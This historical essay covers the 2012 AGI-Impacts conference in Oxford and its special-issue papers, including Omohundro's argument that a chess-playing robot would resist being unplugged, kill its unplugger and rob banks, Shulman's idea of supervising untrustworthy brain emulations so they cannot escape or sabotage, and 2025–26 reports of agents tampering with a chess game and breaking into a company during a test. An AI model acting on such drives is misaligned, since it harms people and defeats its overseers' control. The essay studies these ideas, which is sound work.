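FHI's second Winter Intelligence Conference consisted of two conferences at St Anne's College, Oxford. AGI-12, the AGI community's fifth yearly meeting, ran from 8 to 11 December 2012, and AGI-Impacts took place on the last two of those days. Talks about superintelligence had been a small part of the Thessaloniki programme on the philosophy of AI, but in Oxford they had their own conference, and most of the audience wanted to build general AI.

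### Why the two conferences met together

In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller thanked the AGI community for its openness to questions of security and wrote that its members had initiated the connection. In May 2012, Goertzel (2012), who chaired AGI-12, invited papers for it and announced that FHI would host a related conference on the broader implications of AGI straight afterwards, free to anyone attending AGI-12. The six members of his local committee all worked at Oxford: Bostrom, Müller, Sandberg, Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the philosopher Toby Ord. People who worried about AGI were therefore hosting those trying to build it. The AGI community got its first meeting in Britain, in the centenary year of Alan Turing's birth, and FHI got an audience that it would have struggled to assemble alone.

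Goertzel had ties to both groups. According to an interview by Dambrot (2011), he ran the AI company Novamente and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, but also advised the Singularity Institute.

The timetable made it easy for AGI researchers to attend both conferences. The AGI-12 schedule on PhilEvents lists AGI-12 sessions on the mornings of 10 and 11 December and AGI-Impacts on the afternoons. On the Monday morning the philosopher Aaron Sloman gave a tutorial on how a planet can produce minds, mathematics and music. On the Tuesday morning Goertzel and Joscha Bach led a discussion of a common roadmap to AGI, and that afternoon the same people could hear about the dangers of reaching it. Müller reported that about 150 people came to the main AGI meeting and that the vast majority of them also attended AGI-Impacts. This is good evidence that the researchers were willing to listen,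 but weaker evidence that they were worried, because attending the second conference took little extra effort and it started before their own had finished.

They had already heard the main argument on the Saturday, when Bostrom gave a keynote at AGI-12 on the control problem, the subject of his talks at both of the 2011 conferences. Earlier that day the robot maker David Hanson had spoken about growing friendly AGI with the help of "Lovable Characters". Safety was still a small subject among the builders. The online computer science bibliography dblp lists 38 papers in the AGI-12 proceedings on its page *AGI 2012* (2012). Only two have titles that mention safety or unintended behaviour, both by Bill Hibbard.

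### The call, and the claim to be first

The call for papers, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, went to the AGI community's mailing list and circulated well beyond it. ISPR, a society for research on the feeling of presence in virtual worlds, posted a copy on 19 June (*Call*, 2012). The call named five organisers, all from Bostrom's Oxford programme: Armstrong, Bostrom, Müller, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg. Müller later thanked two sponsors, the European research network that had helped to pay for the Thessaloniki conference and an organisation called Saving Homo Sapiens. The conference's own listing, PhilEvents' *Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI IMPACTS 2012)*, instead names the AGI community and AISB, the British society for AI research, as sponsors. The listing was written before the event and Müller's thanks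 after it, which may explain the difference.

The organisers asked what impact intelligent and superintelligent machines would have, how best to predict it, and how computer science, mathematics and philosophy could together help to estimate it. They also asked which directions of research people should explore and which they should "de-emphasize" or avoid. On safety, they asked how best to make advanced AI systems safe and predictable, and whether anyone could found a rigorous study of control methods that would lead to "implementable security protocols".

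The organisers' other question was how to ensure scientific rigour in a "non-experimental academic field". Nobody could test a claim about what an AGI would do, because there was no AGI to test. The organisers therefore asked for as much rigour as the subject allowed, without defining rigour. One possible substitute for experiment is mathematical proof. In the abstract of his keynote, *Oxford keynote on Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2012) recommended proofs that a system is safe but warned that they "are only as good as the models" of hardware and software on which they rest. Another substitute is to check how earlier predictions about AI turned out, as Armstrong and two colleagues did in their paper. This can show that forecasters are unreliable, but not when AGI will come or what it will do. The description "non-experimental" fitted 2012 better than it fits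 the present, when researchers can test working AI systems for deception and for tampering with their own rewards.

The organisers advertised AGI-Impacts as "the first conference on the Impacts and Risks of Artificial General Intelligence", and Omohundro repeated this on his website. This overstates how new the discussion was. The Future of Humanity Institute had devoted two days of its January 2011 conference to the future of machine intelligence, and Sandberg describes AGI-Impacts as the successor to that conference. The AGI community had also held a workshop on the ethical implications of AGI in 2008.

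Some of those involved treated AGI-Impacts as part of AGI-12 rather than as a separate conference. The Oxford Martin School advertised it as the second part of AGI-12, and Singularity Institute staff described it as a special track.

The organisers had a stronger claim to be first in how they chose and published the work. FHI had put videos, a report and the participant survey from its January 2011 conference online, and the papers from the AGI community's workshops mostly stayed in that community's own publications. For AGI-Impacts, FHI invited papers on this one subject, had reviewers judge them without knowing who had written them, and arranged for an established AI journal to print a selection. It was probably the first conference on the risks of AGI to do all three.

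### From 39 submissions to nine papers

Authors had until 31 August 2012 to send an abstract of 400 to 800 words, and the organisers promised a decision by 30 September. They received 39 submissions and accepted 11 (28 per cent) after double-blind review. With the two keynotes, by Omohundro and the security expert Bruce Schneier, there were 13 possible contributions to the journal. Nine arrived on time and passed a further review by Müller, who also ran them through plagiarism software, which he found very useful for catching sloppy referencing and authors who recycled their own text. One of the nine was Omohundro's keynote, so the journal published eight of the 11 accepted papers, about one in five of the original submissions.

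The low acceptance rate is only modest evidence of quality. The first reviewers saw abstracts of at most 800 words, which is enough to judge an idea but seldom enough to judge an argument. Two of the eight refereed papers were by organisers. Sandberg wrote one, and Armstrong and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the other with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. Hiding authors' names from reviewers gives only a little protection against favouritism in a field this small. Few people other than Sandberg had written at length about copying brains, so a reviewer could easily have guessed that the abstract was his. Müller later reviewed the full papers as editor, and some of them were by his colleagues at FHI.

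Publication also took longer than the organisers had planned. The call promised a special volume in 2013, and the Singularity Institute was still giving that date after the conference. *AGI Impacts conference (Oxford, 2012)* (2013), from the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, described the paper by SZTAKI researcher András Kornai as still to appear. According to the journal's contents page for *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, the papers went online between 8 April and 15 May 2014. Müller's editorial followed on 24 June, eighteen months after the conference, and the journal published a corrigendum in September. By then Müller had dropped "impacts" from the title because most of the submissions were about risks.

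During 2013, FHI released videos of five of the talks, according to *2012 Winter Intelligence Conference videos available*. The speakers were Armstrong, Sandberg, Omohundro, Miles Brundage and Carl Shulman. Only Shulman's talk has no paper in the special issue.

### Schneier on trust

Schneier was a cryptographer and writer on computer security, not an AI researcher. According to Müller, he presented the theory from his new book, *Liars and Outliers*, that security has to grow into a wider discipline that depends on establishing and maintaining trust, and that many actors, including agents of the state, undermine that trust.

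Schneier gave talks on the same theme elsewhere that year, and an abstract in Schneier on Security's *Talks* (2012) sets out the reasoning. Everyone trusts millions of people, organisations and systems every day, almost without noticing. Some people, whom Schneier called defectors, can gain by abusing that trust. If there are too many defectors, they destroy the cooperation they depend on. Societies therefore put pressure on people to cooperate, and he listed four kinds: morals, reputation, institutions and security systems.

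All four would have trouble restraining the kind of machine Bostrom described in his 2012 paper. Moral pressure does not work on an agent whose final goal leaves out morality. Reputation matters to such an agent only while it needs people's goodwill, and institutions such as courts can restrain it only if they can punish it. Security systems remain, but an agent more intelligent than its guards is the most likely to defeat them. Schneier's theory applies better to the people around the machine. Companies and governments that do not trust one another have a reason to hurry and to hide what they are doing, even if each would prefer everyone to be careful.

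Schneier did not contribute a paper to the special issue. Adam Ford also interviewed him while he was in Oxford, and the recording is in Schneier on Security's *Privacy, Security, & the Future* (2013).

### Shulman on untrustworthy copies of brains

Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, started from this kind of competition in his 11 December talk on whole brain emulation, the copying of brains in software. In his abstract for *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, Shulman (2012) argued that if computing power were abundant, emulations could multiply extremely fast, work faster than people and create still more capable successors. He concluded that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane and loyal to the existing human population.

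Shulman feared that other kinds might come first. A brain copy could be good enough to do useful work before it was good enough to preserve a person's character. He imagined early emulations resembling "brain-damaged amnesiacs" that engineers had gradually altered to perform better. A business or government that waited for trustworthy emulations would risk losing an enormous advantage to a rival that did not. The longer the wait, the more likely somebody would be to deploy the untrustworthy kind.

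Shulman proposed shortening the wait by using the untrustworthy emulations to help make trustworthy ones. With a hundredfold improvement in hardware, trustworthy emulations could do anything a human development team could do, a hundred times faster. Untrustworthy ones would need human supervisors to stop them escaping or sabotaging the project, and this would slow them down. He discussed tools for supervising them and argued that research could still go much faster under supervision.

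A calculation that engineers use for parallel computers gives a rough idea of how much supervision would slow a project. If a share *s* of the work has to go at human speed and emulations do the rest *k* times faster, the whole project runs 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times faster. When *k* is 100, the project goes about nine times faster if humans must do a tenth of the work, and about fifty times faster if they must do only a hundredth. Shulman's claim about speed is therefore plausible even if supervision is heavy.

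It is harder to say whether the supervisors could rely on the result. Checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it, as with a mathematical proof, but here the supervisors would have to recognise a trustworthy mind when the workers who built it might want to deceive them. Without a reliable test for trustworthiness, which would itself solve much of the problem, a faster project might only produce an untrustworthy emulation sooner. The same question arises for any AI that is useful before its makers can trust it, and in the 2020s researchers began to study it in language models under the name "AI control".

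### The Turing Prize

With the call for papers, the organisers announced the "2012 Turing Prize for Best AGI Safety Paper", which is unrelated to the Turing Award in computer science. The Singularity Institute funded the $1000 prize, which was for exceptional research on how to develop safe architectures or goals for AGI. Contributions to either conference could win. According to the Oxford Martin School's page, everyone who attended was eligible, but the call on the AGI mailing list limited the prize to presenters.

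The institute named the prize after Turing because he had seen the problem early. Its staff quoted his prediction that once machines could think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They wanted to reward work that made technical progress on the problem as well as drawing attention to it.

The institute announced at the event that Hibbard had won the prize for "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors", a paper on how powerful AI systems might come to behave in ways their makers did not intend and how to prevent it. Hibbard was an emeritus senior scientist at the Space Science and Engineering Center of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He told the university's reporter, Hobson (2012), in *Bill Hibbard Awarded Turing Prize*, that he was not trying to create AI himself and expected IBM, Google, the US defence research agency DARPA or some other large organisation to do it. He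 compared his work to the study of climate change, which is an unintended consequence of industry, transport and warm houses. In both cases great harm could come about without anyone wanting it, although climate scientists can measure a change that has already begun, while Hibbard had to reason about machines that did not exist.

The prize was small and came from an institute with an interest in the subject, so it is not evidence of what the wider field thought of the paper. The Singularity Institute announced Hibbard as one of its four new research associates in the same newsletter that reported the award. The sponsor considered the paper the best on safe goals at either conference, but it is not in the special issue because Hibbard had also given it at AGI-12, and it appeared in that conference's proceedings.

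### The nine printed papers

Müller arranged the papers to start with the danger of general AI, followed by predictions of when it might come and proposals for making it safe and moral. The last paper is about what people might owe to a machine.

| Authors | Discipline | Affiliation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Omohundro | Computer science | Self-Aware Systems, a company he founded | How could a machine with a harmless goal, such as winning at chess, become dangerous, and how could its makers prove that it is safe? |
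| Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Mathematics and forecasting | FHI; Singularity Institute (Sotala) | How good were famous predictions about AI? |
| Ted Goertzel | Sociology | Rutgers University | Can AI keep advancing through specialised systems, or will it need more general ones? |
| Miles Brundage | Science policy | Arizona State University | Can moral rules or moral judgement make a machine safe? |
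| Roman Yampolskiy | Computer science | University of Louisville | How can designers stop a machine from satisfying its utility function by a useless short cut? |
| Ben Goertzel | Computer science | Novamente | Can a machine improve itself radically and still keep its original goals? |
| Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov | Computer science | AIDEUS, Russia | Can a machine learn values from more mature agents instead of pursuing a fixed reward? |
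| András Kornai | Computational linguistics | SZTAKI, Budapest | Would a sufficiently rational and independent machine come to understand what is moral? |
| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | FHI | Could a software copy of a brain suffer, and would it have rights? |

Four of the twelve people who wrote these papers worked for the two institutes that had been drawing attention to the subject for years: Armstrong, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Sandberg at FHI and Sotala at the Singularity Institute. Several of the others had links to them. Ben Goertzel advised the Singularity Institute, and Ted Goertzel is his father. *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox 2014) was published under the Singularity Institute's name, with one of its research associates as co-author. The special issue published this small network's work in a refereed journal but brought in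 few people from outside.

People trying to build general AI were better represented than at the 2011 conferences. Ben Goertzel, Potapov and Rodionov were all doing so and had also given technical papers at AGI-12, so the question of safe goals applied to their own designs. The issue had no authors from large companies or leading university groups in machine learning, although researchers from IBM and Fujitsu had papers at AGI-12, and Moshe Looks of Google and Demis Hassabis had spoken to FHI's audience in January 2011.

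Academic philosophers were also scarce among the authors, which is odd for a project meant to bring them together with people building AI. Brundage, Kornai and Sandberg wrote about ethics, but they came to it from science policy, linguistics and neuroscience. Bostrom and Müller, the two philosophers who did most to organise the conference, contributed no papers apart from Müller's editorial.

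## Papers on why machines may become dangerous and when: Omohundro, Armstrong and Ted Goertzel

The special issue opens with Omohundro's keynote, in which he argued that a robot built only to win at chess could become a killer. The next two papers, one by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh and the other by Ted Goertzel, are about forecasts.

### From missile defence to a utility function

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, began with why people build machines that act on their own. Requiring a human to approve every decision slows a system down, and in share trading or missile defence the slower side loses. Software is also cheap to copy, unless each copy needs a person to look after it. He therefore expected arms races, and thought people would deploy very powerful autonomous systems within about ten years.

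Such machines need a rule for choosing. Omohundro's example was Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. "Prevent incoming missiles from causing harm" is not a good enough rule, because each interception takes two missiles at $50,000 each, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be about to land in an empty field. If *p* is the chance that the rocket will hit something, *H* the cost of the damage, and *q* the chance that the interception works, firing is worthwhile only if *p* × *q* × *H* is more than $100,000. Designers who want many such decisions to be consistent will end up with a utility function. According to a well-known result in economics, an agent whose choices fit no utility function must sometimes behave inconsistently. It might pay a dollar to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the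 apple back.

Omohundro wrote the ideal version of such choices as a formula. At each time step *t*, from 1 to *N*, the machine receives an input *S*ₜ from its senses and then takes an action *A*ₜ. *U* is the value of a complete history of inputs, and *P* is the probability of that history given the actions. The rational action at time *t* is the one that maximises

Σ *U*(*S*₁, …, *S*_N) × *P*(*S*₁, …, *S*_N | *A*₁, …, *A*_N),

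where the sum runs over all the inputs still to come, and the machine assumes that it will also act rationally at every later step. With *s* possible inputs and *a* possible actions, a straightforward calculation takes about *N* × *s*^N × *a*^N steps. Ten inputs, ten actions and ten time steps already require 10²¹.

Real machines can only approximate this ideal. Omohundro called systems "rationally shaped" if they come as close to it as their computing power allows. As computing power grows, the best design changes from fixed responses to learning, then to memory of particular episodes, deliberation and self-improvement. He held that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind have the same dangerous tendencies as the ideal one, and that weaker ones have a reason to become powerful.

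### The chess robot

These tendencies are Omohundro's "drives", subgoals that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. To derive them, he imagined a robot whose utility function rewards it for beating good chess players. (In his slides, *Minds Making Minds* (2011), the utility is the sum of the ratings of the opponents it beats.)

A chess robot wins no games while unplugged, so it gets a higher expected utility if it can stop people from unplugging it. This undermines the assurance roboticists often give nervous onlookers, that they can always unplug a robot. If the robot believes that a roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, it does better still by killing him, since its utility function has no penalty for murder. It would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers in addition to chess, because it would then play less chess. Computing power would improve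 its game, and money would buy chess books and lessons, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

The robot would also want to use its resources efficiently. A better search algorithm takes effort to find once and helps in every later game, so it is best to find improvements early. The robot would divide its resources among its parts so that one more unit would add the same expected utility in each, because otherwise it would gain by moving resources to the part where a unit added more. Omohundro expected that such a machine would eventually redesign itself completely, and that each redesign would make it more rational.

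These drives overlap with the shared means on Bostrom's 2012 list, but Omohundro said more about when a machine would give up its goals. A machine that faces destruction should prefer changing its goals to losing them entirely. He thought a very poor machine might promote a marketer's products for money, and a machine defeated in war might accept terms that preserve some of its original goals. A criminal machine might agree to add obedience to the law to its utility function to avoid prison. So even a single-minded agent may make a deal with someone strong enough to threaten it.

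Omohundro compared the chess robot to a "paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He cited an estimate that 4 per cent of people are sociopaths, but laws and enforcement usually keep them from doing harm. He wanted similar safeguards for machines, along with cooperative goals.

### The step that needs a planner of the whole world

Ordinary chess programs also maximise a number, but they do not try to stop anyone unplugging them. Such a program searches through legal moves and scores the positions they lead to. The plug, the roboticist and the bank are not part of any chess position, so the program cannot compare a future in which it is running with one in which it is unplugged. It therefore has no reason to protect itself, even if it plays better than any human.

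The step from "the robot scores points for winning" to "the robot will stop people from unplugging it" requires an agent that plans over the whole world. *U* has to cover games the robot has not yet started, *P* has to include what happens when somebody pulls the plug, and the possible actions have to include more than moving pieces. Omohundro's formula allows all this because its inputs and actions can be anything. His slides list some of these conditions as assumptions, including that the utility is a function on the environment and that the agent's actions are effective. The drive for resources requires the same kind of agent, since a robot that can only make chess moves cannot rob a bank.

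Whether a robot resists also depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose resisting lowers the robot's utility by *c* and has probability *q* of saving *n* games, each worth *v*. The robot resists if *q* × *n* × *v* is greater than *c*. *n* is very large if the robot cares about every game it will ever play, but at most one if it cares only about finishing the present game, in which case resisting may not be worthwhile.

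Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave a version of the argument that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood. If your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play while switched off, then you should try to stay switched on. He complained that very smart people still argued against this, and recalled audience members standing up, red in the face, to object. The reasoning is sound, but the objectors had better grounds for doubting that a given machine has the kind of goal it requires, a preference about what happens in the world from now on. Later writers have kept the argument and been careful about this point. *The shutdown problem* claims that "many goals incentivise preventing shutdown", but acknowledges that nobody can know for sure which goals future agents will have.

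### Proofs and scaffolding

In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and the other parts of the paper that he posted with it, Omohundro (2013) sorted harmful systems into seven categories, from "sloppy" systems, which their designers meant to be safe, to "sadoprolific" ones, which create as many other systems as possible in order to thwart them. He thought harmful systems would be easier to build than safe ones, because a small change to the utility function is enough to produce any of them once designs for powerful machines are widely available. Safe systems also need more resources just to keep up, because they have to obey limits that harmful ones ignore. Omohundro compared harmful systems to forest fires, which are fairly easy to stop early and extremely hard to contain later.

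To make machines safe, Omohundro relied on formal methods, in which engineers write a mathematical model of the hardware and software and prove that a program running on it will obey stated constraints. Early proofs would show that a system runs only on specified hardware, uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions, and improves itself only in ways that keep these limits in place. A system held to its specified resources could do little to act on a drive to acquire more. He did not expect anyone to prove at first that a machine would behave well in the open world.

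Omohundro's warning that a proof is only as good as its model matters most for a machine with a motive to break its constraints, because such a machine would look for situations in which the model is wrong. Cryptographers face the same problem, and Omohundro cited researchers who had recently shown that one virtual machine could extract a secret key from another on the same computer, using traces left in the processor's instruction cache. He therefore wanted both an external proof that the machine would obey its constraints and a utility function that favoured obeying them. The utility function alone would not be enough, because the machine might misunderstand the constraints or fail to find actions that satisfy them.

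Engineers would also have to check every layer of the system. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the UNIX operating system, had described how to hide a back door in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, without leaving any trace in the source code of the compiler or of UNIX. A correct proof about the source code would not reveal it. Omohundro proposed starting with proof checkers, which are short enough for people to check themselves, and building up trust in more complicated proofs from there. For physical machines he hoped at most for a strict limit on the probability of failure, since a cosmic ray can change a bit in memory.

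The strategy's name comes from stone arches, which are stable when complete but not when half-built. Masons used to lay the stones over a wooden form, then remove it when the arch was finished. Similarly, Omohundro wanted people to build limited systems with proofs of safety, then use them to design more powerful successors and prove those safe. The early systems would also model human values and forms of government.

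This last task is the weak point of the plan, because human values, unlike a limit on memory, are hard to define mathematically. If the early systems work out a definition, the proofs about their successors depend on whether that definition is right, and people will have to judge that without a proof. The plan also fits badly with Omohundro's opening argument that military and commercial rivals would hurry, because proving each stage before starting the next is slow.

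Formal methods have become harder to apply to AI because the most capable systems of 2026 are large neural networks. These get their abilities from training, so there is no specification of what they should do in each situation and no readable program to check against one. Formal methods are still useful for the ordinary software around a neural network, such as the programs that control its access to files and computer networks or switch it off. Omohundro wanted people to prove limits of this kind first.

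### Whether the drives could appear or would appear

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined an earlier version of the argument, in which Omohundro (2008) wrote that the chess robot, without special precautions, "will resist being turned off" and "will try to break into other machines". They separated a weak claim, that a generic AI could develop such drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They considered the weak claim almost certainly true, since each step makes the machine better at the goal it already has, but thought the strong claim needed extra assumptions.

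Their main counterexample was people. If a machine can have any motive a human can have, the argument should apply to humans too, but many humans do not fit it. They do not maximise expected utility, some avoid learning, and many turn down powerful careers. Anyone who holds the strong claim must therefore say either that machines would differ from these people or that these people would change if they became superintelligent. Omohundro's paper gave no real evidence for either.

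They also doubted that a machine would want to become a utility maximiser. Economists have shown that an agent without a utility function can be exploited, but people manage well enough without one. They may make a poor purchase, such as an extended warranty, but they seldom lose money in the same way repeatedly. An equally careful machine would gain little by becoming a utility maximiser and could lose a lot, because a maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, and a machine that does not understand itself well might leave out something it values. The pressure to become rational is strongest where rivals are ready to exploit every inconsistency. Groups may even agree to do without strict rationality so that their members can get along.

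The claim that a machine maximises *some* utility function is also nearly empty, because any series of decisions maximises a sufficiently odd function. To predict that a machine will seize resources at the cost of human lives, we have to assume that its function is fairly simple, or at least leaves out most of what people care about. Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was plausible, because human morality is hard to write as a program and most goals proposed for AI are very simple.

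They suggested treating the drives as an idealised model, like supply and demand curves in economics. A designer could then explain why a particular machine would depart from the model, and whether the departure made it safer. This seems the best use of Omohundro's argument, because the designer has to say which of its assumptions the machine fails to meet.

Armstrong and Sotala's other argument for taking the danger seriously is weaker. They noted that critics had often proposed easy solutions, and that those who warned of the danger had always found flaws in them. But the people who decided whether those flaws were real were mostly the ones giving the warnings, including Armstrong and Sotala.

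### Language-model agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, language models could use computers, and some met Omohundro's conditions better than a chess program does. Palisade Research, an American non-profit, told language models to win against a strong chess program and let them use the computer running the game. Some models tampered with the game instead of finding better moves. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's agents, which had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. According to METR, the agents seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

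Both cases fit the central part of Omohundro's mechanism. Nobody had asked the agents to tamper or break in. They had an assigned goal, could act beyond the task itself, and used means that the assignment neither required nor effectively ruled out. Omohundro had used breaking into a computer to pursue an unrelated goal as one of his own examples, and he had warned that autonomous systems might find subtler security holes than human attackers do.

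Other parts fit less well. Omohundro derived the drives from a lasting goal that makes survival and wealth valuable, but these agents were pursuing an immediate task, and neither episode was mainly about staying switched on or gathering resources for later. The agents also had no explicit utility function written by a designer. Their habits came from training, which may have rewarded whatever produced a good score. In the chess case, Omohundro's robot has the goal of beating good players, and a forged position would not achieve that. A model that alters the game records a win without beating its opponent, which is closer to wireheading, an agent's tampering with its own reward signal, than to buying chess lessons.

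The episodes support the weak claim that unplanned and harmful subgoals can appear, even in systems much less powerful than those Omohundro worried about. They do not establish the strong claim. The chess experiment offered an unusual temptation, and a few striking cases do not show how often such subgoals appear. An agent that cares about a single score also has much less to gain from resisting its operators than one with plans for the next thousand years.

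### Kinds of prediction and five famous cases

Omohundro's paper contains no date for his robot, and Armstrong and his colleagues counted it as a prediction all the same. They used the word for any statement about future AI that events could show to be false, and divided such statements into four kinds:

- Timelines and outcomes give dates for milestones, such as Turing's estimate of when a machine would pass his test.
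- Scenarios have the form "if this happens, that will follow". One example is that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment.
- Plans are claims that a certain method will succeed, such as whole brain emulation.
- Issues and metastatements are claims about problems that AI will meet, or about the field as a whole.

They also listed six ways of making a prediction. A causal model derives the outcome from underlying causes, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The "outside view" bases a prediction on how similar cases turned out. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Many predictions combine several of these.

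| Prediction | Kind | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal for the Dartmouth conference of 1956 | Plan | Expert judgement, outside view |
| Dreyfus's "Alchemy and AI" (1965) | Issues and metastatements | Outside view, non-expert judgement, philosophical argument |
| Searle's Chinese room (1980) | Issues and metastatements, scenario | Philosophical argument, expert judgement |
| Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) | Timelines and scenarios | Expert judgement, causal and non-causal models, some philosophical argument |
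| Omohundro's "AI drives" (2008) | Issues and metastatements | Philosophical argument, expert judgement |

The Dartmouth conference gave the field its name. Its organisers wrote that ten men working for two months could make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including getting machines to use language and to improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues thought a sensible reader in 1955 should have believed them, because the organisers included Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, had a record of turning hard problems into working models, and had divided the task well. The organisers went badly wrong because they had captured part of a concept in a formal model and assumed the rest would follow. In 2014 Armstrong and his colleagues could still write that nobody had completed any of the tasks. Machines now use language fluently, but they learned it from examples. The organisers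 had expected people to describe each feature of intelligence precisely first, which nobody did for language.

Dreyfus's predictions were much better, although he had no training in AI and his tone infuriated those who had. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he pointed out that language is ambiguous and depends on context, which did prove very hard for computers to handle. But he also claimed that digital machines might be near their limits and that researchers should look to non-digital ones. By 2014 digital computers could beat any human at chess and translate most texts well enough to follow. The paper he gave in Thessaloniki shows that he had not changed his mind.

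Searle had explicitly placed no limit on what machines could do, so the case study drew predictions from the intuitions behind the Chinese room. One was that programs built on symbols with suggestive labels, such as "red" or "block", would fail because the labels gave the machine no understanding. The decline of that kind of AI since the 1980s supported this prediction. Another was that a team building AI from brain-like components would have a better chance than one writing ordinary programs. In 2014, Armstrong and his colleagues thought it was too early to judge this second prediction. Neural networks, which borrowed an idea from the brain, have succeeded since then, but they run as programs on ordinary chips. Their success therefore counts against the prediction if "components" means physical parts, as Searle's view requires.

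Nine volunteers checked the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's book. They received 172 statements in random order and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They made 531 assessments: 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false, 172 false and 58 that they could not classify. About 43 per cent were true or weakly true, which Armstrong and his colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. Kurzweil's own reviews had credited him with 102 correct out of 108, and 127 out of 147. The trend in computing power on which he relied deserves more trust than his judgement of his own record.

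They were harsher on his "Law of Accelerating Returns", the claim that evolution, technology and computing all speed up according to one pattern. They tested this by asking whether the pattern would have survived small changes to history. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of complex life by millions of years, and a worse plague could have held back Europe, so the law conflicts with what biologists and historians believe. Moore's law passes the same test, because it is hard to imagine an industrial civilisation of the past fifty years in which computers did not steadily improve.

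In *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, Müller summed up the five cases as "poor, especially the optimistic ones". This is harsher than the paper, in which the optimist Kurzweil did rather well. Five famous predictions are too few to show which kinds of prediction or which methods are reliable. The comparison between Dartmouth and Dreyfus shows only that good credentials and careful planning did not guarantee a better forecast.

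### The 257 predictions

There was more evidence on dated predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 included a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed these in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), and the special issue paper summarises the results.

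The predicted dates for AI, leaving out those after 2100, had a standard deviation of 26 years and showed no sign of converging over time. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years away, and according to the Singularity Institute this was as true of predictions from the 1950s as of those from the 2000s. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death.

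Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than anyone else. The 2014 paper repeats it, with a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. In 2016 the website AI Impacts reported that the comparison was a mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each prediction was made, and "expert judgement" was one of the methods, as it is in the 2014 paper's scheme. The two standard deviations therefore do not compare experts with non-experts, and the data leave open whether the two groups differ.

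The rest of the analysis still holds, including the clustering at 15 to 25 years and the theoretical reason for distrusting experts on AI timelines. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. People who predict human-level AI get no such feedback. Armstrong and his colleagues added that effort is easier to forecast than insight. A manager can estimate how long a building will take, but nobody can say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, which has been open since the nineteenth century. Predicting a date for AI would therefore be reasonable if it needed only more computing power, but nobody had much basis for doing so if it needed new ideas.

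Like the answers to the 2011 Oxford survey, the 95 predictions tend to come from people who expect AI. Someone who always predicts AI "in about twenty years" will eventually be right, so if some of the later predictions came true, that would be weak evidence of skill.

### Ted Goertzel on narrow and strong AI

Ted Goertzel asked what the next stage of AI progress would require, rather than when human-level AI would arrive. According to its abstract, on the Lifeboat Foundation's page *The path to more general artificial intelligence*, his paper compares six areas in which people had applied AI: heart pacemakers, socialist economic planning, computer-based trading, self-driving cars, surveillance, and medicine. He concluded that programmers would have to merge "narrow" and "strong" AI to get from narrowly defined tools to software that could act independently in complex environments. By strong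 AI he meant general intelligence, not the claim about real understanding that Searle attacked under the same name.

The six cases make the reasoning easy to follow. A narrow program can run a pacemaker well because the device has one job in a body that behaves fairly regularly. A car meets situations that no programmer listed in advance. Socialist planning is the extreme case, since a planner has to deal with a whole economy. As the environment becomes more varied, the designer can settle less beforehand and the machine has to work out more for itself. Six chosen examples can illustrate this, but they can't show when the change will come.

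According to *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, he expected progress in AI to depend increasingly on contributions from strong AI for at least the next decade, and more likely for the next 25 years. Counting from 2014, that means until at least 2024 and more likely 2039. He thought the time was right because computing power and the supply of data had grown exponentially and people understood the "complex logic of intelligence" better.

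As of 2026, the direction of the forecast looks right. Companies that once wrote a separate program for each task now often adapt a general language model, and software agents carry out long tasks on their own. The merging has happened too, in that general models call on specialised tools such as calculators, search engines and proof checkers. Pacemakers still work without any of this, as one would expect from his distinction.

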